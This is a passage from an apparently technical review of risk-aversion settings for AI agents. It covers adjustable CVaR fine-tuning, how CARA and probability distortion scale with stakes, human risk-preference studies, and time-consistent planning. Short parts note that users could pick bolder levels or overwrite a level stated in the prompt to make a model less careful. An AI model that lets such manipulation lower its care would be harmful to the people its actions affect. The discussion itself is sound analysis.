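The adjustable model performs almost as well as a model trained specifically for each level, even though it never trained on these levels. It also does about as well as picking the best of the five fixed models each time, so a developer can store one model instead of five.

Blending two fixed models worked less well. For α = 0.2, the researchers mixed the word scores of the models trained at 0.1 and 0.3, and the blend scored only 7.20 on Safe-RLHF. Such a blend can't easily produce an answer that neither model is likely to give. Suppose one model nearly always refuses, the other nearly always complies, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. Mixing their scores equally produces the balanced answer only about 5% of the time.

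Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the model can perform at risk levels between those used in training, but the limit is too loose to be informative in this experiment. It includes a term of at least 2h/α_min times the full range of possible scores, where h is the gap between training levels and α_min is the lowest level. With h = 0.2 and α_min = 0.1, this term is four times the full range, and no drop in score can exceed the full range. The test scores are therefore the only evidence that the model handles these intermediate levels.

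The language model's behaviour outside the trained range is less certain. A version trained only on levels from 0.1 to 0.5 scored 9.01 on Safe-RLHF at α = 0.8, compared with 9.19 for the full version. That difference is small, and Schneider and colleagues report that their robot remained stable beyond its training range. But the language model was not tested below α = 0.1, and Liu and colleagues mention that energy planners commonly use levels from 0.1 down to 0.01. At 0.01, a sample of 64 answers would yield a single worst answer per prompt, so a developer who cares about very rare failures would need many more samples.

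### How much does adjustability buy?

On Safe-RLHF, the adjustable model outscores the one fixed at 0.1 by only 0.02 to 0.06 points at the four tested levels, while scores typically vary by about 0.2 between training runs. Choosing a level that is too bold lowers scores much more than choosing one that is too cautious. At α = 0.2, the model fixed at 0.9 scores three points lower than a model trained at that level. Poor training may explain part of this deficit, because the model also scores below the most cautious one at α = 0.8, where a model trained at 0.9 should do well.

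The setting changes the model's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues scored only the worst fifth of answers at every setting, raising the setting from 0.16 to 0.46 reduced the Safe-RLHF score from 8.55 to 6.12. An operator would accept this only if answers improved overall, but on the worst four-fifths of answers, the adjustable model set to 0.8 beats the model fixed at 0.1 by just 0.05. On this task, the less cautious settings make the worst answers clearly worse and have almost no measured benefit.

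Film reviews are a better case for adjustability. At α = 0.8, the model fixed at 0.1 scores 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the adjustable model and 0.91 for the model trained at that level. Even here, being too bold lowers the score more than being too cautious. The model fixed at 0.9 falls short by 0.39 at α = 0.2, while the model fixed at 0.1 falls short by 0.12 at α = 0.8. The 0.12 gap could easily be chance, because IMDB scores vary by about 0.25 between runs and there were only five runs.

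These results seem to favour a single cautious level, but the tests hardly measure whether too much caution makes answers less helpful or varied. Liu and colleagues recommend larger values of α for casual conversation and creative writing because it can. The Safe-RLHF score measures only harmfulness, so a model that politely refused every request would probably score well. Researchers would need to measure helpfulness at different values of α to find out whether the setting is worth having.

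In one sample conversation, a user asks how to poison their boss, and the model refuses at every setting. At α = 0.2, it suggests talking to the boss or looking for another job. At α = 0.8, it adds that anyone making a lethal poison should work under a licensed professional. The second answer is worse without being more useful to anyone with a legitimate purpose.

### Small models and automatic scoring

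The main results come from Pythia-70M, which at 70 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Liu and colleagues repeated the safety test with models of 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters and reached the same conclusions. However, all twenty scores for the fixed models rise by exactly 0.05 in the first repeat and by 0.11 or 0.12 in the second. Separate training runs would normally differ by irregular amounts, so these repeats are weak evidence that the method works on larger models.

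The small model may also make prompting look worse than it is. A Pythia-70M with no safety training, prompted with a description of the desired risk level, scored 0.98 on Safe-RLHF at α = 0.2, compared with 8.54 for the adjustable model. That gap mostly reflects the value of fine-tuning. The adjustable model also outperformed the model trained to take its level from the prompt, which is a fairer comparison.

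Reward models supplied both the training signal and the main test scores, so a model could learn to score well without becoming safer. As a check, Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4, judge the answers. The best of the five fixed models won 42% to 47% of its safety comparisons with the adjustable model and about half of those on the other two tasks. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one scorer's quirks, but no people judged the answers.

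### The model's own variation

In this method, the "outcomes" are different answers that the model might give to the same prompt, and α controls how much the worst answers count. The most important limit is that α doesn't cover uncertainty about what happens after somebody acts on an answer.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a guaranteed 40 or a 50% chance of 100, and the model always recommends the gamble in the same words. Its answers don't vary, so CVaR equals the average score at every level of α, and the method measures no risk even though the user would have a 50% chance of getting nothing. So setting α to 0.1 could make a model less likely to produce a toxic reply without making it any more cautious with a user's money.

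The objective could cover such risks if each score depended on how the model's decision turned out. A financial agent would need many simulated or real results for the same decision, including bad ones. Liu and colleagues didn't try this. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning on lottery choices is closer to what such an agent needs, but they trained a separate model for each attitude to risk.

### Who may move the setting?

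An adjustable level makes several of the arrangements that Clatterbuck and colleagues list easier to provide, since one model could offer a menu of levels or follow each user's preference within limits. It does not settle who has the authority to choose the level, and it can be misused. Liu and colleagues warn that people could deliberately choose a larger α to make a model less careful, and they recommend that developers control who can change the level and monitor its use. For medical, legal and emergency applications, they advise limiting users to a tested range, recording each choice, and keeping separate safety filters and human oversight.

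The way a model receives its risk level affects how easily a developer can enforce those limits. If the level is a sentence in the prompt, a user may be able to write a conflicting one. A number that goes directly into the network is harder for users to change, as long as the developer runs the model. Anyone who can download the model could set the number themselves.

The tested range also needs a limit on the cautious side. Liu and colleagues warn about users who choose too bold a level, but the boat crashed most often at its most cautious setting, and the walking robot with α = 0.05 stopped advancing. A developer should therefore test the whole range on the actual task before offering it, and measure useful work as well as accidents.

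The range of available risk levels could differ between users. Schneider and colleagues suggest that amateurs should operate the team's robot in its risk-averse mode, while the neutral and risk-seeking modes restore its full abilities. A developer could similarly let ordinary users make an agent more cautious but require special permission to make it bolder. This would suit tasks where boldness endangers other people, but it would suit a rescue robot less well if refusing to cross a barrier left somebody without help.

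Users of these controls still have to decide which number to pick. Liu and colleagues say that choosing α for a particular use remains unsolved, and that people who use CVaR in other fields usually follow a regulation or compare several values. They suggest estimating α from people's choices, but that would bring back the measurement problems described earlier. With an adjustable agent, a developer can at least compare several values by running the same cases at each setting, without retraining.

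## Can one fixed level suit both small and large stakes, and different kinds of decision?

An operator might choose a risk-aversion level by watching an agent make small purchases, then have the same agent manage a pension. Whether the level still makes sense depends partly on which parameter the operator fixed. With a fixed CVaR level or power distortion, the agent is proportionally as cautious about large sums as about small ones. With a fixed CARA coefficient, it is nearly neutral about small sums and extremely cautious about large ones. People's behaviour falls between the two and also varies with the kind of decision.

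### Multiplying every payoff

CVaR and the power distortion give outcomes weights that don't depend on the size of the payoffs, so doubling every payoff in a gamble doubles its value. An agent that uses either one ranks two gambles the same way whether the stakes are $10 or $10 million. Under the power distortion with k = 1.32, a 50% chance of winning a prize of any size is worth 80% of the gamble's average payoff.

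CARA does the opposite. The coefficient a and the payoff x appear in the formula only as a product, so multiplying all payoffs by 20 has the same effect as multiplying a by 20. With a = 0.01 per dollar, the agent values a half chance of a prize as follows:

| Prize | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $4.90 | 98% |
| $100 | $50 | $38 | 76% |
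| $1,000 | $500 | $69 | 14% |
| $10 million | $5 million | $69 | 0.001% |

The certainty equivalent stops rising because the utility 1 − exp(−a·x) never exceeds 1. A 50% chance of any prize therefore has an expected utility below 0.5, which is the utility of receiving ln(2)/a (about $69) for certain.

Both kinds of agent can make bad decisions when the stakes change. In one of Clatterbuck and colleagues' examples, a coin flip wins $10 or loses $1. When the stakes are multiplied by 100,000, it wins $1 million or loses $100,000. An agent with any k below about 3.46 accepts both versions, even if $100,000 is all the user has. The CARA agent in the table accepts the small version but refuses any coin flip that could lose $70, however much it could win.

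An agent with a power distortion still responds to how far apart the outcomes are. Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. It has the same average as the small flip, 4.5, but isn't a scaled-up copy of it. With k = 1.32, the agent values it at about −199,000 and refuses it.

None of the three parameters accounts for the user's wealth. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by the same amount, so the agent treats a $100,000 risk the same way for a millionaire as for someone with $100,000 in savings.

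### People become more cautious as prizes grow

A risk-neutral person makes four safe choices on Holt and Laury's price list. With real prizes of a few dollars, participants made 5.2 on average. The average rose to 6.0 when Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20, to 6.8 at 50 times and to 7.2 at 90 times. At 90 times, the riskier gamble paid $346.50 or $9, and six of the 18 participants avoided it in every row where it could pay $9.

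A fixed k predicts that people make the same number of safe choices as the stakes grow. Five safe choices correspond to a k between 1.16 and 1.57, and seven to a k between 2.25 and 3.60, so no single k fits both. With a fixed CARA coefficient, the predicted number rises far too much. A coefficient of a = 0.2 correctly predicts about five safe choices for the small prizes, but it predicts nine at 20 times the stakes, where people made six.

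Only 37 people faced the two largest sets of prizes, so the averages for those prizes are rough. The increase at 20 times the stakes is more reliable. In Holt and Laury's later experiment, each person saw only one version of the list, and people made an average of 5.7 safe choices for small real prizes and 6.7 for large ones. With hypothetical prizes, the averages were 5.6 for small prizes and 5.7 for large ones.

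To fit the whole range of prizes, Holt and Laury used a utility curve with two parameters:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r)))/a.

This function is CARA when r = 0. Their estimates, r = 0.269 and a = 0.029, match most of the average choices closely. But the curve has a ceiling, as CARA does, and it shouldn't be used for stakes far larger than those in the experiment. It values a half chance of $10 at 73% of the average payoff, $100 at 57% and $1,000 at 15%, and it values a half chance of any prize, however large, at no more than $77. A developer who fitted this curve to a user's choices about dinners and train tickets would get an agent too risk-averse to help the user buy a house.

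### Rabin's theorem

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that caution about small bets can imply absurd caution about large ones. Suppose someone maximises the expected utility of their final wealth and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. This person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

Refusing the small bet means the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did. Each of those 110 dollars is therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the last hundred. Since the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, this decline repeats every few hundred dollars, and dollars far above the person's current wealth add almost no utility.

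The result is easy to check with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The least cautious CARA agent that refuses the small bet has a risk-aversion coefficient of a ≈ 0.00091. That agent also refuses any bet with an even chance of losing more than ln(2)/a, or about $760, however much it could win.

Rabin's conclusion doesn't follow if people evaluate the gain or loss from each gamble rather than their final wealth. Refusing the small bet then doesn't show how they value dollars at other levels of wealth. Holt and Laury's data fit this view. After the high-stakes round, participants went through the low-stakes list again. Of the 46 who had just won $77, 21 made as many safe choices as they had the first time, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. But a developer can't avoid Rabin's conclusion this way for a CARA agent, because its choices don't depend on wealth. If it refuses the small bet once,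 it will refuse it at every level of wealth.

*Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) extends the argument to settings where the probabilities are a person's own judgements, and Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility. Their result may seem surprising for the power distortion, because an agent with k = 1.1 makes the reasonable choices of refusing the small bet and accepting an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $2,000.

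An agent may refuse a small bet on its own but accept it when it considers the user's other risks too. With k = 2, the agent values the small bet alone at −$47.50. Suppose the user's other income is already uncertain, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000. Adding the bet barely widens the spread of the total, so the agent values the total about $2 more with the bet and accepts it. The agent would still refuse only if k were above about 3.3, and at that level it would value a half chance of $100 alone at about $10. A developer who sets k must therefore also decide whether the agent evaluates each gamble separately or considers everything the user has at stake.

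### The same people in different domains

In 2002, the psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published a questionnaire about risk-taking in domains including money, health, recreation, ethics and social life. They found that few people were consistently cautious or consistently bold. But the differences between domains mostly reflected how risky and how rewarding people thought each activity was. Someone who climbs mountains but avoids shares may think climbing is safer or more enjoyable than most people do. If an agent has its own estimates of danger and benefit, its risk-aversion level might therefore need to vary less between domains than the questionnaire scores suggest.

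Real financial choices show a similar mixture. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. Each employee chose coverage for five kinds of insurance and decided how to invest their retirement savings. The researchers ranked the employees by how much risk they accepted in each decision and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

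| Pair of decisions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Retirement savings and any kind of insurance | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The correlations between insurance choices fell only slightly when the researchers adjusted for differences in people's risk of illness and disability. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as demographic details did. Some of the correlation may arise because employees chose all five kinds of insurance on one worksheet. Investment choices were very weak predictors of insurance choices, although the link was somewhat stronger among people who seemed more financially sophisticated.

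Einav and colleagues estimate that a single personal level could explain the choices of just over 30% of the employees across all six decisions. Even this figure overstates the support for one level, because their model adjusts for each domain by the same amount for every employee. An employee can therefore count as consistent while being much more cautious about health than about investments, as long as everybody else is too. The result supports keeping a user's position relative to other people when the agent moves to a new domain, but not keeping the same k.

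How cautious people are relative to one another can change when the stakes differ greatly. In *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared the deductibles (the part of a loss the household pays itself) that households chose in three kinds of property insurance. They also examined the same households' choices of liability cover, where far more money is at stake. Households' ranking by risk aversion was stable across choices with similar stakes but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this. A developer therefore can't assume that the users who are most cautious in small matters will also be the most cautious in large ones.

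People may also treat losses differently from gains. Laury and Holt found that most participants in their cash experiments were risk-averse about gains but roughly neutral about losses. An agent with a fixed α, k or a can't reproduce this difference, because subtracting the same sum from every payoff leaves its risk premium unchanged. The case for reproducing it is weak, though. With hypothetical payments, more than half of those who were risk-averse about gains were risk-seeking about losses, but this reversal was much less common with cash.

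Still, risk preferences in different domains seem to be related. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond money*, found that risk preferences in both economic and non-economic settings predict financial decisions. Some apparent inconsistency may come from summarising people with one number. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, point to measurement error and to separate traits such as prudence, which leads people to save more when their future income becomes less certain. A CARA agent has no separate setting for prudence, because the parameter *a* determines both its prudence and its risk aversion.

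### Adding a second number

A developer can make an agent that distorts probabilities more cautious about large sums by also giving it a gently curved utility function. The agent still distorts the probabilities with k, but applies them to utilities instead of dollars. For small gambles, the curve is almost straight, so nearly all of the agent's caution comes from k. For gambles that are large compared with the risk tolerance R = 1/a, the curve is the main source of caution.

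The second number could come from the user's finances, for example by setting R to a fraction of their wealth. If the developer has to elicit both numbers, questions at one scale aren't enough, because a cautious answer could come from either the distortion or curved utility. Insurance questions at two scales can separate them. Someone with a pure power distortion would pay exactly twice as much to cut a deductible from $1,000 to $500 as to cut it from $500 to $250. Curved utility makes the first cut worth more than twice as much, because it removes the worst part of the loss.

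Even with choices at several scales, the estimate of risk aversion may be a range. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) applied a model with curved utility and distorted probabilities to households' choices in three lines of insurance. They derived upper and lower bounds on each household's parameters from its choices.

A different remedy makes the weight of an outcome depend on its size. In 2024, the philosophers Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson objected that both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory, which distorts probabilities, treat risk the same way whether the stakes are trivial or enormous. Their objection concerns payoffs measured by how much they matter to the person, so diminishing marginal utility of money doesn't answer it. They defend weighted-linear utility theory, which Clatterbuck and colleagues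 also discuss in their appendix. With p for the probability of each outcome and x for its value, a gamble is worth

Σ p·w(x)·x / Σ p·w(x).

If the weight w(x) on a payoff x falls as x rises, worse outcomes count for more. When all the possible payoffs are close together, their weights are nearly equal and the agent is nearly risk-neutral.

The table shows what several agents would pay for a half chance of a prize, as a share of the gamble's average payoff. The combined agent has R = $1 million. The weighted agent measures value in dollars and uses w(x) = 1/√(1 + x/10,000), whose two adjustable numbers are the $10,000 scale and the power of one half.

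| Agent | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distortion, k = 1.32 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | 98% | 14% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1 |
| k = 1.32 with R = $1 million | 80% | 80% | 78% | 10% | 2 |
| Weighted-linear | 100% | 98% | 46% | 6% | 2 |

The combined agent never values a 50% chance of a prize at more than about $512,000, however large the prize, while the weighted agent's valuation keeps rising with the prize. That ceiling may suit a household but would severely restrict a large company. The weighted agent comes closer to following the advice that people should ignore risk in small matters. Its weakness is that the theory doesn't specify which weights to use, and a developer who allowed any falling curve of weights would have to elicit far more than two numbers.

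### A level for each domain

A developer could use a table instead of a formula, with one level for health, another for investments and so on. The table would need one level per domain, or more if each domain is divided into bands by the size of the stakes. Six domains with three bands each would need 18 levels.

Eliciting six separate domain levels from each user is unrealistic. With gambling tasks of typical reliability, a good estimate of one level takes about twelve sittings, so six would take 72. The adjustment in Einav and colleagues' model suggests a less demanding design, in which the developer sets a typical level for each domain from data on many people and each user supplies one number that shifts all of them. This could fit many users badly, because the model explained the choices of only about 30% of the employees, but noisy personal estimates for every domain could easily be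 worse.

Setting a separate risk-aversion level for each band of stakes can also produce plainly bad choices where two bands meet. Suppose an agent uses k = 1.1 for prizes up to $1,000 and k = 2 above that. It values a half chance of $990 at $462 and a half chance of $1,010 at about $252, so it prefers the smaller prize at the same odds. A formula that changes k smoothly with the size of the prize avoids this.

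Some decisions also belong to more than one domain. A travel assistant considering a cheap connecting flight before a hospital appointment is deciding about both money and health. The developer has to specify which risk-aversion level applies, and anyone who wants a less cautious answer has a reason to describe the decision as purely financial.

### A mild level with a hard limit

Mild risk aversion gives little protection against rare disasters. A power distortion multiplies the weight of a very unlikely worst outcome by only about k, and CVaR multiplies it by at most 1/α. Suppose an agent can earn a sure $100 by accepting a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the user's $200,000 home. A risk-neutral agent counts that risk as a $20 cost. With k = 1.32, the cost is about $26, so the agent still accepts. It would need a k of about 5 to refuse, but it would then value a 50% chance of $100 at about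 $3.

A separate limit on irreversible harm can rule out this bet without making the agent overly cautious about everything else. The agent would use a mild level of risk aversion to choose among actions whose chance of such harm stays below a cap. Someone would also have to decide, at least, which outcomes count as irreversible and how high to set the cap. A developer or regulator could decide both for all users, so each user would supply only the mild level.

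The cap has to be above zero, since almost any action carries some remote chance of disaster. It also has to cover the combined risk of many actions. An agent that accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the home on each of 1,000 independent occasions has about a 10% chance of losing it. The developer would need to set a total allowance for a month or a year and subtract each risk from it. The cap also depends on the accuracy of the agent's probability estimates, which are hardest to check for very rare events.

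### What a fixed level has in its favour

An agent with a fixed α or k is easy to test because multiplying every payoff by the same amount doesn't change its choice. An auditor can therefore use $10 gambles to learn how it will choose between the same gambles scaled up to $10 million. Its choices also don't depend on whether payoffs are entered in dollars or cents, whereas with CARA it is easy to get the units wrong. Small gambles are a less reliable test of language models, since several of the strongest ones become more cautious as the stakes rise.

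A fixed α or k also stops people from making the agent bolder by dividing a large gamble into small ones. Suppose a CARA agent has a = 0.00001 and faces a 50% chance of winning $1 million, which it values at about $69,000. A seller could divide this gamble into 1,000 claims, each paying $1,000 on the same coin flip. If the agent evaluates each claim separately, it values them at $498.75 each, or almost $499,000 in total. With a fixed α or k, the values of the separate claims add up to exactly the value of the whole gamble.

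This protection doesn't extend to independent gambles. An agent with a fixed k may refuse each of a hundred favourable coin flips but accept all of them as a package, so its choices still depend on how someone groups them. A CARA agent avoids this problem because its certainty equivalents for independent gambles add up.

One fixed level may be enough for an agent with a narrow job. Holt and Laury note that a constant risk-aversion coefficient can predict choices well at one scale of payoffs. If a purchasing agent deals only with orders between $50 and $500, a developer can test one level across that range and block larger orders. Using a single level becomes a serious problem when one agent handles both grocery orders and mortgages.

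Some of the variation in people's risk tolerance may also be error, which an agent that calculates exactly would have no reason to copy. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, asked people how much they would pay for various lotteries. The logarithm of the price rose linearly with the logarithm of the prize. If the slope is 0.9, for example, a prize ten times as large raises the price only about eightfold, so people look more cautious as the stakes grow. Khaw and colleagues explain this pattern by imprecision in how people process numbers, without assuming that anyone dislikes risk.

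But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same large numbers had no such effect when Holt and Laury's prizes were hypothetical. Losing all of one's savings also does more than a thousand times as much damage as losing a thousandth of them. A developer has good reason to ignore differences that disappear when users get a clear explanation of the same choice or answer it again. But the agent should still take extra care with losses that would change a user's life.

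## Can the level change during operation without making the agent inconsistent?

An agent is time-consistent if it later makes the choices that it planned at the start. An agent that uses CVaR can fail this test even if its level, α, stays fixed, because keeping to the plan may require α to change along the way. The level can therefore change without making the agent inconsistent, provided the agent allowed for the changes when it planned. Most methods that adjust the level automatically don't plan for the changes, and their levels depend on sensor readings or network errors instead of anybody's tolerance for risk.

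### A coin flip followed by a choice

Suppose an agent with α = 0.5 compares plans by the average of the worst half of their outcomes. It faces a fair coin flip. Heads pays 200, and tails leads to a choice between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100. Every result after tails is below 200, so the tails results make up the worst half. Their average is 40 if the agent takes the sure amount and 50 if it gambles, so before the flip it plans to gamble.

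If the coin lands tails and the agent applies α = 0.5 to what remains, it values the gamble at zero and takes the 40. To keep to its plan, it has to compare plain averages, which means switching to α = 1. In general, the level consistent with the original objective is the share of the remaining outcomes that belong to the worst α of the whole task. Here that share is 1, because all the outcomes after tails belong to the worst half. If the agent had started with α = 0.25, only half of the outcomes after tails would belong to the worst quarter, so its level would become 0.5 and it would take the sure 40, as planned.

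After heads, the share is zero. If heads led to a further choice on top of the 200, that choice would not affect the original objective, so the agent could throw away 40 without lowering its score. A designer who wants sensible behaviour after good luck has to add a rule, such as choosing the option with the higher average whenever options have the same CVaR.

An agent that reapplies α = 0.5 can also be exploited. Before the flip, it would pay 5 for a contract that binds it to gamble after tails, because 50 − 5 is more than 40. After tails, it would pay 30 to get out of the contract and take the sure 40. It would end up with 5 instead of the 40 it could have had without the contract.

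The power distortion has the same problem. With k = 2, the agent values the plan to gamble at 81.25 and the plan to take the 40 at 80, but after tails it values the gamble at only 25. Unless its designer discounts later rewards, a CARA agent avoids the problem because past results cancel out of its comparisons. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the coefficient must also shrink by 1% per step, to about 0.37a after 100 steps, for the agent to keep to its original plan.

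### Fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare three ways to apply CVaR over time. A fixed agent applies the same α to the remaining outcomes at every step, like the agent that takes the 40 after tails. A precommitted agent evaluates the whole task from the start and adjusts α after each event to stay consistent with that evaluation. A nested agent also applies the same α at every step, but to values that already reflect risk aversion at later steps.

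In one simulation, an agent starts at the top left of a grid. It can head right towards a goal with a reward of 3 or left towards an exit with a reward of −2. It sometimes slips down a row, twice as often when moving right, and falling off the bottom gives a reward of −15. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, including those next to the bottom edge. The fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back after slipping. The nested agent heads for the exit from the start.

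Of the three agents, only the fixed one is inconsistent, but the other two have drawbacks. The nested agent's caution compounds with each step. In another example, with α = 0.1, it accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. That loss lies four steps away, and at each step the agent considers only the worst tenth of what follows. An operator who chose α = 0.1 to guard against the worst tenth of outcomes would get an agent that guards against the worst 0.01%.

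The precommitted agent's behaviour is harder to defend to someone watching it. On the bottom row it takes chances that it would refuse if it had started there, only because it might have been luckier earlier. This will seem reckless to a user who cares only about what can still happen, but sensible to one who cares about results over the whole task.

There is little evidence about which version people would want. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage learning task, and it beat a risk-neutral model for about 40% of them. But the task was too simple to distinguish the three versions. They suggest that people may drop an earlier plan and reassess the risk when their losses so far seem irreversible, which future experiments could test. Until then, a developer who elicits α from single gambles also has to decide how the agent will apply it over time. On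 the grid, that decision alone determined whether the agent pursued the goal.

### An error in the planning method

A precommitted agent needs a way to work out its future levels. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current α to the agent's description of its situation and calculating the best plan backwards from the end of the task. Many researchers adopted the method and generally believed that a fine enough grid of levels would give the best plan for every starting level at once. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the method can choose the wrong plan no matter how fine the grid is.

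The error is easiest to see by treating CVaR as a game. The agent must commit to a plan before an imaginary opponent reweights the probabilities to make the average result as low as possible, without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. The 2015 method reverses this order, so its calculations let the agent adapt each choice to the opponent's weights.

In the counterexample, α is 0.5 and a fair coin decides between two situations. The first pays 10. In the second, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble with a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50. If the agent plans to gamble, the worst half of outcomes averages −14. If it plans to take the 0, that half averages 0, the best any plan can achieve. The 2015 method gives a value of 4 because it lets the agent gamble if the opponent puts more than 60% of the weight on the second situation and take the 0 otherwise, but no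 real plan can do both.

The method still gives the right value for a plan that doesn't depend on the opponent's weights, and Hau and colleagues note that their result doesn't affect methods that keep a running total of rewards. Gagne and Dayan, however, based their calculations for the precommitted agent on the 2015 method, so the agent's route across the grid may not be the best one for α = 0.18. Their smaller examples and the coin flip above don't depend on that method.

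Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that the problem goes beyond one algorithm. In their example, agents that start with α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 can all reach the same situation with a current level of 0.5. Each needs a different action there to follow its own best plan, so a policy based only on the situation and the current level can't choose the right action for all three. They recommend training separate policies for the risk levels that matter.

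The proof doesn't rule out every adjustable agent, because it covers only policies whose sole extra input is the current level. A policy that also stored its starting level could tell the three cases apart. Methods that keep a running total of rewards find the best plan for one starting level at a time, so a developer who offers an adjustable CVaR setting for long tasks should give the agent both its starting level and the running total.

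### Rules that adjust the level automatically

All the adjustments above serve one objective, set at the start. Other methods change the objective itself as the agent's surroundings or knowledge change. Four of these methods use a rule to set the level, and a fifth replaces the level with a set of possible weightings.

*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) makes an agent more cautious in situations it has rarely seen. One network learns to imitate the output of another network with random, frozen weights. Its error is larger in unfamiliar situations, so the error serves as a measure of novelty. The agent's risk level is α = e^(−u), where u is the error divided by its running average and a lower α means more caution. An average error gives an α of about 0.37, and twice the average gives about 0.14.

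They tested the rule on two simulated walking robots whose friction and weight varied by up to 20%. On the four-legged robot, the adaptive agent earned at least 14% more reward than the neutral agent and the agents with fixed levels. On the one-legged hopper, it only matched the best fixed level, α = 0.75, but that level earned about 60% as much as the adaptive agent on the four-legged robot. Across their experiments, they report up to seven times fewer failures than with fixed levels. With the rule, a developer needn't search for a good level for each robot.

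Their evidence that the best level changes with conditions is weaker. On a small grid with lava and wind, the lowest failure rate came at α = 0.5 in a strong wind from the training direction, and at 0.1 and 0.9 in winds from two new directions. Each rate comes from only 100 runs, and about ten levels were compared, so chance could produce differences this large even if every level worked equally well.

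Novelty doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to the agent's lack of knowledge, since an unfamiliar situation may involve no chance at all. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. Its agent keeps several value networks and uses the disagreement between them to measure how little it knows about an action. The agent is neutral about chance and applies α only to this disagreement. For each action, it favours the α at which its estimate of the risk from disagreement has changed least during training.

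They tested the method on a pole-balancing task, three Atari games, a packing problem and a simulated drone. The drone results come from 500 test flights per agent with 2, 6 or 12 obstacles.

| How the drone's level is set | Success, 2 obstacles | Collisions, 2 obstacles | Success, 6 obstacles | Collisions, 6 obstacles | Success, 12 obstacles | Collisions, 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
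| Neutral (α = 1) | 88% | 4% | 74% | 10% | 52% | 25% |
| Lower-tail rule | 84% | 9% | 73% | 15% | 54% | 25% |
| DRL-ORA | 92% | 6% | 81% | 13% | 64% | 28% |

With 12 obstacles, DRL-ORA reached the target 12 percentage points more often than the neutral drone, a gap too large to be luck, but it didn't collide less often. The neutral drone neither reached the target nor collided in 23% of flights, compared with 8% for DRL-ORA, so most of the gain came from flights that would otherwise have gone unfinished. An operator mainly worried about crashes would have no reason to prefer DRL-ORA.

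The packing problem involves no randomness, yet DRL-ORA still earned more reward than agents with fixed levels. Its α therefore seems to help partly by controlling how the agent explores as it learns, which has little to do with how much risk a user will accept.

**Spread among bad outcomes.** *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) is the source of the lower-tail rule in the table. The rule measures how far the worse half of the predicted returns spreads below the median, and adjusts α during flight as that spread changes. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of tiny drones, reports that the drone flew fast in open space and cautiously in clutter, and succeeded more often than with fixed levels. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, however, the rule did no better than the neutral drone. They were promoting a rival method, so an independent comparison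 would be more convincing.

The simplest signal for changing the level is the distance to an obstacle. In *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023), a simulated boat sets α to the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by 10 metres, the range of its sensor, and uses α = 1 when it detects nothing. In 500 easy environments, it reached the goal 95% of the time, compared with 94% for the best fixed level. In 500 hard ones, the figures were 81% and 78%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

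The best method Zhang and colleagues tried on their boat uses **a set of weightings** instead of picking an α for each situation. For each action, it assumes the worst weighting of the predicted returns within a small distance ρ of equal weights. The agent then takes the action with the highest average under its worst weighting. They compared this method with the two rules above, using both ordinary training and their own training with varied weights.

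| Training | Level during the test | Boat, hard layouts | Indoor drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best fixed level | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| Ordinary | Distance rule | 74.0% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary | Lower-tail rule | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| Varied weights | Best fixed level | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Varied weights | Distance rule | 80.0% | 75.7% |
| Varied weights | Lower-tail rule | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| Varied weights | Worst weighting in the set | 86.7% | 84.3% |

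Most of the improvement in success rate comes from the new training. With that training, considering a set of weightings adds four percentage points on the boat's hard layouts and almost nothing for the drone. The two older rules never clearly beat the best fixed level and sometimes do much worse. These tests are all simulations with noisy success rates, but they give a developer little reason to expect much from changing the level automatically.

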